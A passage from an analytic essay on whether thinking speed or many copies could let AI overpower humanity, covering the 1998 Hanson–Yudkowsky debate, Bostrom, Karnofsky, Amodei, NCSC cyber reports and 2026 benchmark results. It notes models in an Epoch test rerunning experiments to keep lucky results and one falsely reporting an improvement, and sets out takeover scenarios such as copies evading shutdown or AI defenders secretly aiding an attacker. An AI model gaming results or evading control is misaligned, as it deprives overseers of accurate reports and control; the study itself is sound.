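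By 17 September the two men were arguing about what would count as evidence. Hanson asked which processes Yudkowsky would accept as analogies for growing intelligence, and suggested the growth of the world economy, cities, scientific progress and several others. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He said he neither knew nor cared about very rapid economic growth. He expected specific technologies to produce minds with a billion times a human's raw power, and thought only technical knowledge could show whether this was likely. The next day, in a message titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whether the experts on Yudkowsky's side even meant the same thing by a "strong" Singularity and why, if so many of them agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis.

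Both positions have weaknesses. Historical analogies can't rule out something new, and Hanson's list contained no case of minds that ran faster than people. But the technical case depended on a molecular manufacturing technology that nobody had, and Yudkowsky said he took Drexler's word about it.

Vinge stayed out of most of this debate. He told More that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. Yet in *Singularity*, a message of 16 September, Vinge (1998) reduced his idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than earlier ones. Neither claim specifies a rate, and he allowed for a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no Singularity at all. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions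 about timing but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. The objections about pace therefore largely do not affect Vinge's concept, but they matter a great deal to the speed argument, which is entirely about pace.

### What recent growth figures show

AI systems now produce text many times faster than people, so economic statistics offer a partial check on Hanson. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the growth in US output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 33 years. Quarterly figures vary much more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualised rate for that quarter alone, when manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3%. Growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged an annualised rate of about 1.6%, so one strong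 quarter is not enough to show a surge.

Output per hour is a fairly good measure here because it counts only the hours that people work. If fast machines were doing most of the economy's work, output would rise sharply while human hours stayed flat or fell, and the figure would be many times higher. So there has been no general speed-up on the scale of Hanson's 40% a year. This fits what Hanson and More said about bottlenecks and slow adoption, and it also fits Finney's threshold, under which the figures would look ordinary until machines took over a large share of the work.

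A few years of data are also not enough to distinguish a one-time jump in productivity from a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI makes the economy 5% more productive and firms take five years to adopt it, growth is about one percentage point higher in each of those years and then falls back. During those five years, the figures look the same as they would if growth had risen permanently.

Productivity statistics are least useful in the case that worried Finney. A laboratory whose machines had done decades of research in a year would add nothing to measured productivity until it sold or used the results, so people watching the published figures would have no warning if it kept the results to itself.

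## From speed to the power to overcome humanity

A laboratory that has secretly done decades of research in a year still has to turn its lead into power over other people. Anders Sandberg looked at that step in his comment for the 1998 debate. He wanted to know when a technology would be "dominant", meaning that it gave its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and he set demanding conditions:

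- Nothing else can stop it, including simple countermeasures such as hiding and infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing a similar or competing technology.
- Its owner can detect anyone who tries.
- Its owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. The United States could not control their development worldwide, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet the conditions either, because it would emerge among competing groups, after plenty of earlier research and prototypes.

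Speed helps most with staying ahead. If one owner had the only mind running at k = 1,000 for four years, it would provide 4,000 years of thought, perhaps enough to find a way to sabotage every rival project. A one-week lead would provide 19 years of thought but only seven days to act on it.

Speed helps somewhat with detecting rivals. If the owner taps 20,000 hours of phone calls a day, a mind at k = 1,000 can listen to all of them, because it has 24,000 subjective hours in each calendar day. A thousand copies at human speed could do the same, but neither method would detect a rival who avoided using the phone.

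Speed does much less to make a mind hard to stop. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a mind at k = 1,000 has the equivalent of three weeks to think, but it can't move the building it runs in. Speed also doesn't affect whether anyone is willing to risk a counterattack.

These are conditions for lasting dominance, which requires more than defeating everyone once. A fast mind that could disable all its rivals in a single surprise attack wouldn't first have to spend years watching for new ones.

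Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more areas, so a group must be above some minimum size to keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that this minimum lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. A single fast mind could try to learn all the specialties itself. At k = 10,000, it could work through a thousand doctorates in less than six months, if its memory could hold them all. It would still lack the practical skill that people pick up only by handling equipment. The other way to reach Sandberg's minimum is to run a great many minds, and the argument took roughly this form in the 2020s.

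### A fast civilisation studies a slow one

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast minds. Stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit per second, and over a month and a half the bits form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then scientists have theorized that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space, and they use the later pictures to work out its physics. They eventually conclude that rather dim, tentacled aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and that our universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computer.

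A million years after that, the aliens explain how to signal back. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read their physics papers and break into their servers. They solve the alien equivalent of protein folding in about a century. Then they send orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some mailed vials. The contents assemble themselves into molecular machines, which build better ones, and only then can the humans act quickly by their own standards. Since the aliens first made contact, half a billion years have passed for the humans and three days for the aliens.

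Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion, 60,000 times Vinge's million. At that ratio, the ten years between pictures last about five milliseconds for the aliens. If the parcel takes one alien day to arrive, the humans wait 167 million years for it. Yudkowsky has them survive the wait by freezing nearly everyone and leaving a crew of nine geniuses in charge, with later generations replacing them. A lone mind would have to keep to its plan for the whole wait.

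The story adds to the speed argument mainly by answering the problem of the thin data link. Yudkowsky argues that people extract very little of the information in what they see. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but the first picture has 4.2 million bits, which allows up to 4.2 million halvings. He thought an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

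This is a good reason to doubt that a slow link makes a fast mind harmless, but it gives only an upper limit on what the mind could learn. Much of each picture repeats the one before, and pictures of falling apples will never reveal a guard's password. The humans in the story also receive far more data than a prisoner on a slow line would. At one picture every ten years, they have about 100,000 pictures, or 52 gigabytes, by the end of the million years they wait to learn how to reply. Vinge's prisoner, on a good 1993 modem, could receive only about half a picture in five subjective years.

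The humans in the story also have advantages other than speed. Their average IQ is 140, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and the aliens' Einsteins may be no better than our undergraduates. The humans also have a whole planet of scientists. Without their speed, their plot would take half a billion alien years, and the aliens would presumably notice it. But the story doesn't show that humans of ordinary ability could have carried out the plot against aliens as clever as themselves.

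### Speed as an aid to intelligence

By 2010 speed had a supporting role in the argument. Chalmers argued mainly for an intelligence explosion, and used fast hardware to explain why its later steps would follow quickly. He also considered a combined explosion of speed and intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor can do the same. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four calendar years, if physics sets no limit. After 20 generations, however, the machines are about a million times faster but only 6.7 times as intelligent.

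Uploads illustrate how speed could lead to greater intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy any cleverer, so uploading alone is not a path to minds beyond the human level. But uploads that ran on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might find such a path much sooner than we could. In this version of the argument, uploads hardly need to defeat anyone through speed alone, because they need their speed advantage only until they have designed something better than themselves.

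Chalmers also identified a gap between explosive growth and power. Some abilities are self-amplifying, meaning that having more of the ability makes it easier to build systems with even more of it. Designing computers or writing programs might be like this. Most abilities that people care about, including the ability to take over the world, are not self-amplifying, so they would grow explosively only if they rose along with one that is. Each ability has to be considered separately. The ability to break into computers probably improves with programming skill and speed, but the ability to command an army's loyalty may not, since soldiers take time to trust anyone.

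The AI researcher Marcus Hutter followed up on Chalmers's distinction in 2012. He compared what members of a sped-up society would experience with what ordinary humans outside it would observe. Hal Finney had pointed out in the 1990s that people who all speed up together don't experience faster progress. They only see the outside world slow down. At k = 1,000, a politician in the sped-up society who serves a four-year term is in office for 35 hours by the outsiders' clocks.

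So speed gives members of the fast society no advantage over one another, and it gives the society power over outsiders only if the two groups compete for something, such as electricity or land. Hutter's comparison also helps explain why a fast society might not use that power. Its members would have their own rivalries, which might matter far more to them than an outside world that seemed nearly motionless.

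### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fast mind its current name, "speed superintelligence", and listed it as one of three types of superintelligence. Some years earlier, he had written that better mental architecture and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power. The book's account of how a machine might take control relies on abilities such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. Speed would improve all of these, but so would thinking better or running more copies.

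His examples at k = 10,000 and k = 1,000,000 are strongest where everything the mind needs is already on the computer. *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes him as saying that an upload at the lower speed could read a book in a few seconds. That is about right, since a book that normally takes six hours would take 2.2 seconds, and the upload could read 40,000 such books in a day. Writing a thesis from existing sources would speed up in much the same way.

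Dealing with a whole planet is harder for it. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world, which at k = 1,000,000 is more than 18 subjective hours. A mind that controlled machines everywhere would have to let them make their own decisions or wait about 37 subjective hours for the round trip to those on the other side of the world. It could run a copy of itself at each site, but then it would no longer be one mind, and the copies would have to stay in agreement.

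Hanson doubted that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, says Hanson repeated this criticism in his review. The arithmetic gives him some support, since it would take about 8,000 minds at k = 1,000,000 to match humanity's total hours of thinking.

But most people aren't doing research or guarding computers. If the world has ten million researchers, ten minds at that speed would put in as many hours as all of them, even if the researchers never slept. And the fast minds might only need to beat the few thousand people who protect some critical system. Hanson's objection is better understood as being about what the world has besides thinking, such as factories, mines, tools and trained hands, since ten fast minds would start with none of these.

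### From one fast mind to millions of copies

In the 2020s, several writers argued that AI could be dangerous at much lower speed ratios if there were far more minds. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a foundation that funded AI safety research, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to create it.

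The number is so high because training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and a copy that works at human speed uses 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The training computation would be enough to run one copy for 317 million years. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies for the following year. If the hardware allowed it, they could instead do the same total work with 317,000 copies at k = 1,000.

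Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the copies cooperating and finding somewhere to run where people can't switch them off, not on anyone building a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. He suggested that they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and set up a base beyond the reach of the authorities.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined many minds running at moderately high speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought the physical world would often hold them back. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described a country of 50 million such minds that could take ten cognitive actions for every one of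 ours. He thought a national security adviser should regard it as an extremely serious threat.

| Source | Number of minds | Speed ratio k | Years of thinking per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| Bostrom's faster upload | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | About 1 | Several hundred million |
| Amodei (2026) | 50 million | 10 | 500 million |

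Amodei's country does 500 times as much thinking as Vinge's prisoner, and nearly all of that thinking comes from the number of minds. The country also comes closer to meeting Sandberg's minimum size, with room for specialists in every field. Amodei's figures are also easier to believe, because companies already run many copies of one model at once, while nobody has shown a general-purpose mind working at k = 1,000,000.

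This version loses most of the gap in reaction time. If a government takes a week to respond, a mind at k = 1,000,000 has 19,000 years to prepare its next move, while Amodei's geniuses have ten weeks. Running many copies can't make up for this when a task needs serial thought.

So people would have time to see what such a population was doing, if they were watching and could follow it. The greater danger is that the machines would do too much for anyone to check, and that people would come to depend on their work. Relying on many copies would also make it harder for the machines to overcome humanity. The copies may all share one blind spot. They could also be caught in more ways than a single fast mind could, since their owner can see how much electricity they use, and a plan that needs a million participants fails if a few of them report it.

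### Fast machines on both sides

All these scenarios are much less alarming if the fast minds face equally fast opponents. A decisive advantage would then have to come from a head start, greater numbers or ability, or some feature of the contest that makes equal speed more useful to one side.

Computer security does have such a feature. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Suppose a human attacker needs 30 days to turn the fix into a working attack, and a hospital needs one day of thinking to install it, plus nine days of waiting until it can safely take its systems offline. The hospital is protected 20 days before the attack is ready. If both sides think a hundred times faster, the attacker needs only about seven hours, but the hospital still has to wait nine days and is exposed for most of that time.

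David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, explained the imbalance in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker has to find a way in and avoid notice, while a defender often has to persuade other people to accept a disruption, such as an hour without the payment system, and faster software doesn't make them agree sooner.

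Defenders have an advantage too. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they have fixed a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. But users still have to install the fixes, and the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urged organisations to get ready for a large number of them.

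Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It described them in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and Martin (2026) gives the details in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Human attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out an attack step by step. Security testers first built such tools to probe their clients' defences. The tools worked faster than human attackers without them, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. They could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

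None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The NCSC said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

This is fairly good evidence for one part of the speed argument, that machines can cause much more harm by doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, without any better ideas than people already had. Persistence matters here as well as speed, because an attacker that never tires can try every way in. The same evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that speed gives anyone a decisive advantage, since an organisation that guards against the usual methods can keep out even a very fast attacker who knows only those methods.

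This reassurance has limits. The NCSC could count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and quiet ones are the most likely to be missing. Many organisations had known about good practice for years and still hadn't followed it. Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody could yet rely on automated defences. People chose the targets in these attacks, so we can learn little from them about what an AI with its own goals would do.

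A week after its report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Finding a flaw that nobody planted takes skill as well as speed. If attackers get models like these, the November finding about familiar weaknesses may soon be out of date.

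Fast AI defenders help humanity only if they are on its side. If the attacker is an AI pursuing its own goals, the people defending against it may be relying on copies of the same model, or of another that its developer trained in much the same way. Those copies might refuse to fight the attacker, or secretly help it. People could instead use an older model that they have more reason to trust, but it would probably be less capable. Failing to understand the attack would be a much larger handicap than thinking half as fast as the attacker, and running the older model faster might not fix it.

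## Whether more thinking time yields more results

How much a faster mind gains depends on how steeply the work rises as a problem gets harder. In many searches, each further step doubles the number of possibilities to check. Suppose a planner can look 30 steps ahead in a year. Running a million times faster, she could do a million subjective years of work in that year, but she would see only about 50 steps ahead, because 20 doublings multiply the work by just over a million. A burglar who tries every code on a combination lock gains even less, because each extra digit multiplies the number of codes by ten. The same speedup lets her open locks with only six more digits.

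Other problems get harder more slowly, and there speed buys far more.

| How the work rises | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the problem's size | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
| With the square of the size | 32 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| With the cube of the size | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |
| Doubles with each step | 10 more steps | 20 more steps |

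Only the top row gives results in proportion to k, as the speed argument assumes.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the bleakest possibility, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle" and doesn't expect. In this scenario, most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for linear gains, and earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only logarithmically more than one. If a field gained one unit of results each time its total thinking doubled, a thousand years of thought would yield about 10 units, and another million years would bring the total to about 20.

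The writer Ramez Naam made a milder version of the objection. He argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability handles a problem 1.41 times the size, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.) The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor as intelligent as itself. Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed, but an AI could use more of it to design a better successor.

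### Easier versions of hard problems

The essay's more general reply is that the steepest estimates are usually for solving the worst case of a problem exactly, which people rarely need to do. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If someone who checks every possible route can just manage 20 cities, a millionfold speedup gets her to 24. But with better methods, people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

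People also change the problem to suit the machine. For example, they paint lines on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that can't find its way as well as a human worker.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mathematics forbids large gains. But it supports the speed argument less than it seems to, because the gains came from better methods. A fast mind that kept checking every route would still be stuck at 24 cities. To get further, it would have to use some of its extra time to find a better method, and nobody knows how such discovery scales with time.

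Small advantages can also add up, so a machine that is somewhat better at each decision can be nearly certain to win a contest made up of many decisions. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with a 2016 program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program about 94% of the points in a single game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

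Diminishing returns matter less in a contest than in technical progress. Looking a few moves further ahead than an opponent may be enough to beat him every time, even if seeing those extra moves takes a million times the work. But if a fusion reactor's design needs 40 more steps and the speedup yields only 20, the reactor still can't be built, however far ahead of others its designers are.

### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

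One mind running at 1,000 times human speed and a thousand minds running at human speed both do a thousand years of thinking in a calendar year, but which gets more done depends on the work.

Yudkowsky describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody, for example, could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. He estimates that if humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary 2013 processor could run a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

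Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, gave the classic account of why extra people are a poor substitute for time. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Say five programmers have two months of work left, and five newcomers join them. If each newcomer needs a programmer's full attention for a month, the team makes no progress in the first month, and all ten do the work in the second. The project finishes no sooner than it would have without the newcomers, and it finishes later if the ten also have to spend time keeping one another informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form nearly half a million.

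Brooks's argument applies less well to software minds, because a firm could copy one that already knew the project, and the copies wouldn't need a month of training. But they would still have to divide the work, wait for one another's results and agree on how the pieces fit.

In his 1985 afterthought, Solomonoff argued that expertise in two subjects is more useful in one mind than split between two people working together. He guessed that a machine equal to the whole computer science community could therefore be at least three to ten times smaller than he had first estimated. He was writing about one larger machine, but a fast mind could get some of the same benefit by learning both subjects. At k = 1,000, a second four-year degree would take it 35 hours. Solomonoff offered no evidence for the size of the effect, and he didn't mention that two experts combined in one mind are likely to share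 the same blind spots.

A single fast mind's lack of variety matters most for problems that need an unusual idea. If one person in a hundred would ever think of the idea, a group of a thousand different people would include about ten who would. One fast mind has a 1% chance of being such a person, however long it thinks. A thousand copies of that mind have the same 1% chance, so on such problems adding minds helps only if they think differently.

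Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game as evidence that crowds think inefficiently. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, which chose each move by majority vote, typically among about 5,000 people. Yudkowsky judges that the team played far better than its strongest regular members could have alone. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example. Kasparov's advantage over the voters was also skill rather than speed, so the game mostly compares the quality of thinkers with their number.

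### What speed costs

In *The Age of Em*, a book about what a society of uploads would be like, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. A firm would then pay about as much for one mind at k = 1,000 as for a thousand at k = 1. He explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the brain does a great many slow things at once, so electronic hardware could speed up a lot before running into difficulty. Above a million times human speed, each further 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, and the premium would become infinite at some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

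When one fast upload costs the same as several slower ones, the better choice depends on the task. Hanson expects people to pay for speed when a project is in a race with others, when someone has to win an argument or negotiation, and above all when the parts of a job have to fit together closely. One very fast upload might write every part of a large program, or fill the top thousand management posts of a big company. But it would be less suited to each of those jobs than a specialist, and it would lose time switching between them. Slower specialists would do better on work that can be split into separate parts.

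Hanson's estimate is for hardware that nobody has built. Companies that run today's language models pay a premium for speed at much lower speeds, because their chips do more total work when serving many users at once. Similarly, Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that ordinary processors had barely gotten faster at running a single chain of steps since 2004, while manufacturers kept adding more processors side by side. By then he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and thought better algorithms would matter more. If running more minds stays cheaper than running them faster, the people who pay for machine thinking will mostly buy more minds, except where they need serial thought.

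### A thousand years at a desk

All this assumes that a human-like mind could keep working. A long human career lasts about fifty years, which is 18 days at k = 1,000 and 26 minutes at k = 1,000,000. Beyond that, there is no human example to go by. Vinge's prisoner needs only a few subjective years to plan an escape, well within the length of a career, but the scientist who is supposed to do a millennium of research in a day would have to work far longer than any human has.

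Fatigue is probably the easiest problem to fix. An upload's owner could save a copy of it when it was fresh, let it work until it was tired, then start again from the saved copy. Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most of the work in his imagined society. But a restored copy doesn't remember what the tired one learned, so this method suits routine tasks much better than long investigations.

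Staleness is a harder problem. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, lose flexibility with experience, so an upload could no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. Three hundred subjective years pass in about three and a half months at k = 1,000 and in under three hours at k = 1,000,000. His figure is an educated guess, but it is much lower than Vinge's few thousand years.

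A sped-up researcher who relied on human colleagues would have to wait for them. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, which shows that one person can do a great deal alone. But after he announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a gap in it, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. At a speedup of k = 1,000, his seven years would take two and a half days. If a human referee then took two months to review the proof, he would wait 164 subjective years for the reply.

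Yudkowsky addresses the loneliness of fast minds by imagining a whole civilisation running at high speed in a box, with a slow internet connection to everyone else. Each mind would then have company and critics at its own pace. On Hanson's pricing, however, a town of a thousand minds at k = 1,000 costs as much as a million minds at human speed, so the argument now depends on the number of minds as well as their speed.

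Even a lively town of fast minds would run short of fresh data. Its scientists could get more out of old measurements than people have so far, but some questions can't be answered by thought alone. For example, a poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes roughly nine times as many voters, however long anyone studies the first thousand answers.

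### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can make them write more of it or try the same question many times. This is the closest thing to an experiment on thinking time, because the model stays the same while the amount of thinking changes.

For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked examples. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and further ones tended to send the model into repetitive loops. Majority votes over as many as 64 answers from the original model still scored lower. But the 1,000 examples had trained the new model to reason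 at length, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of more time from the effect of training.

Michael Hassid and colleagues got a less encouraging result the same year in *Don't Overthink it*. They drew many answers to each question from the same model and found that the shortest chains of reasoning were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. They also tried running several attempts at once, stopping when the first three finished, and taking a vote among those three. This did better than an ordinary majority vote and took up to a third less time. Long thinking may not itself do harm, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, but the extra time clearly wasn't enough to correct those attempts.

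Some problems require a long chain of reasoning. In 2025, Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that for some networks, one long chain of reasoning is worth exponentially many short ones, and they confirmed the advantage in experiments with language models. Similarly, in a maze with 20 forks in a row, a solver who only has time to guess at each fork gets through about once in a million attempts, while one who has time to back out of dead ends gets through after at most 20 wrong turns.

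Repeated attempts help more when there is a reliable way to check the answers, because a single success in a thousand tries is then enough. If the only method is to pick the most common answer, and the model usually makes the same mistake, more attempts make it more likely that the mistake is picked.

A long-lived mind would also have to learn from its own attempts, or more practice would not improve its results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models improve as they repeatedly play a complex board game. The first results suggest that they struggle to improve.

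None of these experiments increases thinking time anywhere near a millionfold. Their results apply to models trained to reason at a certain length, and a model trained for longer work might keep improving for longer.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then fit a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizons were around an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

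The 27 hours is the time a person needs, and the model may need far less time or more. The rise also came from new models replacing old ones, so it reflects better training and greater ability more than extra thinking by the same model.

Still, horizons suggest how quickly success falls off as work gets longer, which affects what a fast mind could do with its time. If a model with a 27-hour horizon makes irreparable errors at a constant rate, it would complete a month-long task of 160 hours about 1.6% of the time. With a reliable checker, it could retry until it succeeded, which would take about 61 attempts on average, or under ten hours of outside time at k = 1,000. A year-long task of 2,000 hours would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> attempts. Each extra 27 hours doubles the number of attempts, so a million times as many attempts would add only about 540 hours to the length of task it could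 manage.

But in METR's curve, the odds of success fall with some power of the task's length. If the odds were inversely proportional to length, the same model would complete the year-long task about once in 75 attempts. So whether extra speed would let a model that can do day-long tasks complete year-long ones depends on the curve's shape at long task lengths, where there are hardly any tasks to test it on.

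The time-horizon scale is also uneven and imprecise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

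Results are weaker on tasks that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, who had objected to fast takeoffs years before, looked at work inside AI companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that at an 80% success rate, extrapolations like METR's overstate the length of tasks models can handle by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Much real work lacks the clear instructions and clear finish of benchmark tasks.

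Some evidence suggests that returns haven't yet fallen off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to that summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much extra machine thinking went in. Without knowing that, they can't judge the return, because doubling the pace would be an excellent result from twice as much thinking but a poor one from a hundred times as much.

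### An invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The standard to match was a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

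On a generous reading, Sol's best attempt achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% after accounting for the attempt's much slower training and excluding improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although its write-up reported one.

When the two models stopped making progress, both used their budgets to rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results. The best of 20 runs of a useless method will typically land almost two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 more than three. Giving more time to an AI researcher that works this way makes its results look better without improving them, and running it faster would only mislead it or its owners sooner.

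The models lacked more than knowledge, since newer ones that had apparently memorised the human method still didn't match it, and neither did Fable 5 when it had the paper to read. But each model tried this one problem only once, and the models may have lacked good experiments more than thinking time. In TasteVal, another test from the same month, a newer model chose its experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

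### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics should be the speed argument's best case. In 2013, Yudkowsky described it as a field limited only by how fast its researchers think, since they don't have to wait for telescope time or for cells to grow. Proof-checking programs also solve the problem that spoiled the Epoch test, because they let a machine check whether it has succeeded.

In December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

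These proofs are strong evidence against the view that hard mathematics is out of reach because the search is too large. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold had argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear running out of work. The machines also did more than check cases for exceptions. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

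These results are weaker evidence about speed, because the quality of the models, the number working together and the human direction all changed along with the amount of thinking. The models of 2025 already wrote far faster than any mathematician but didn't produce comparable results. The models of 2026 knew more and reasoned better, and some worked in teams. When Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December, it used a group of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

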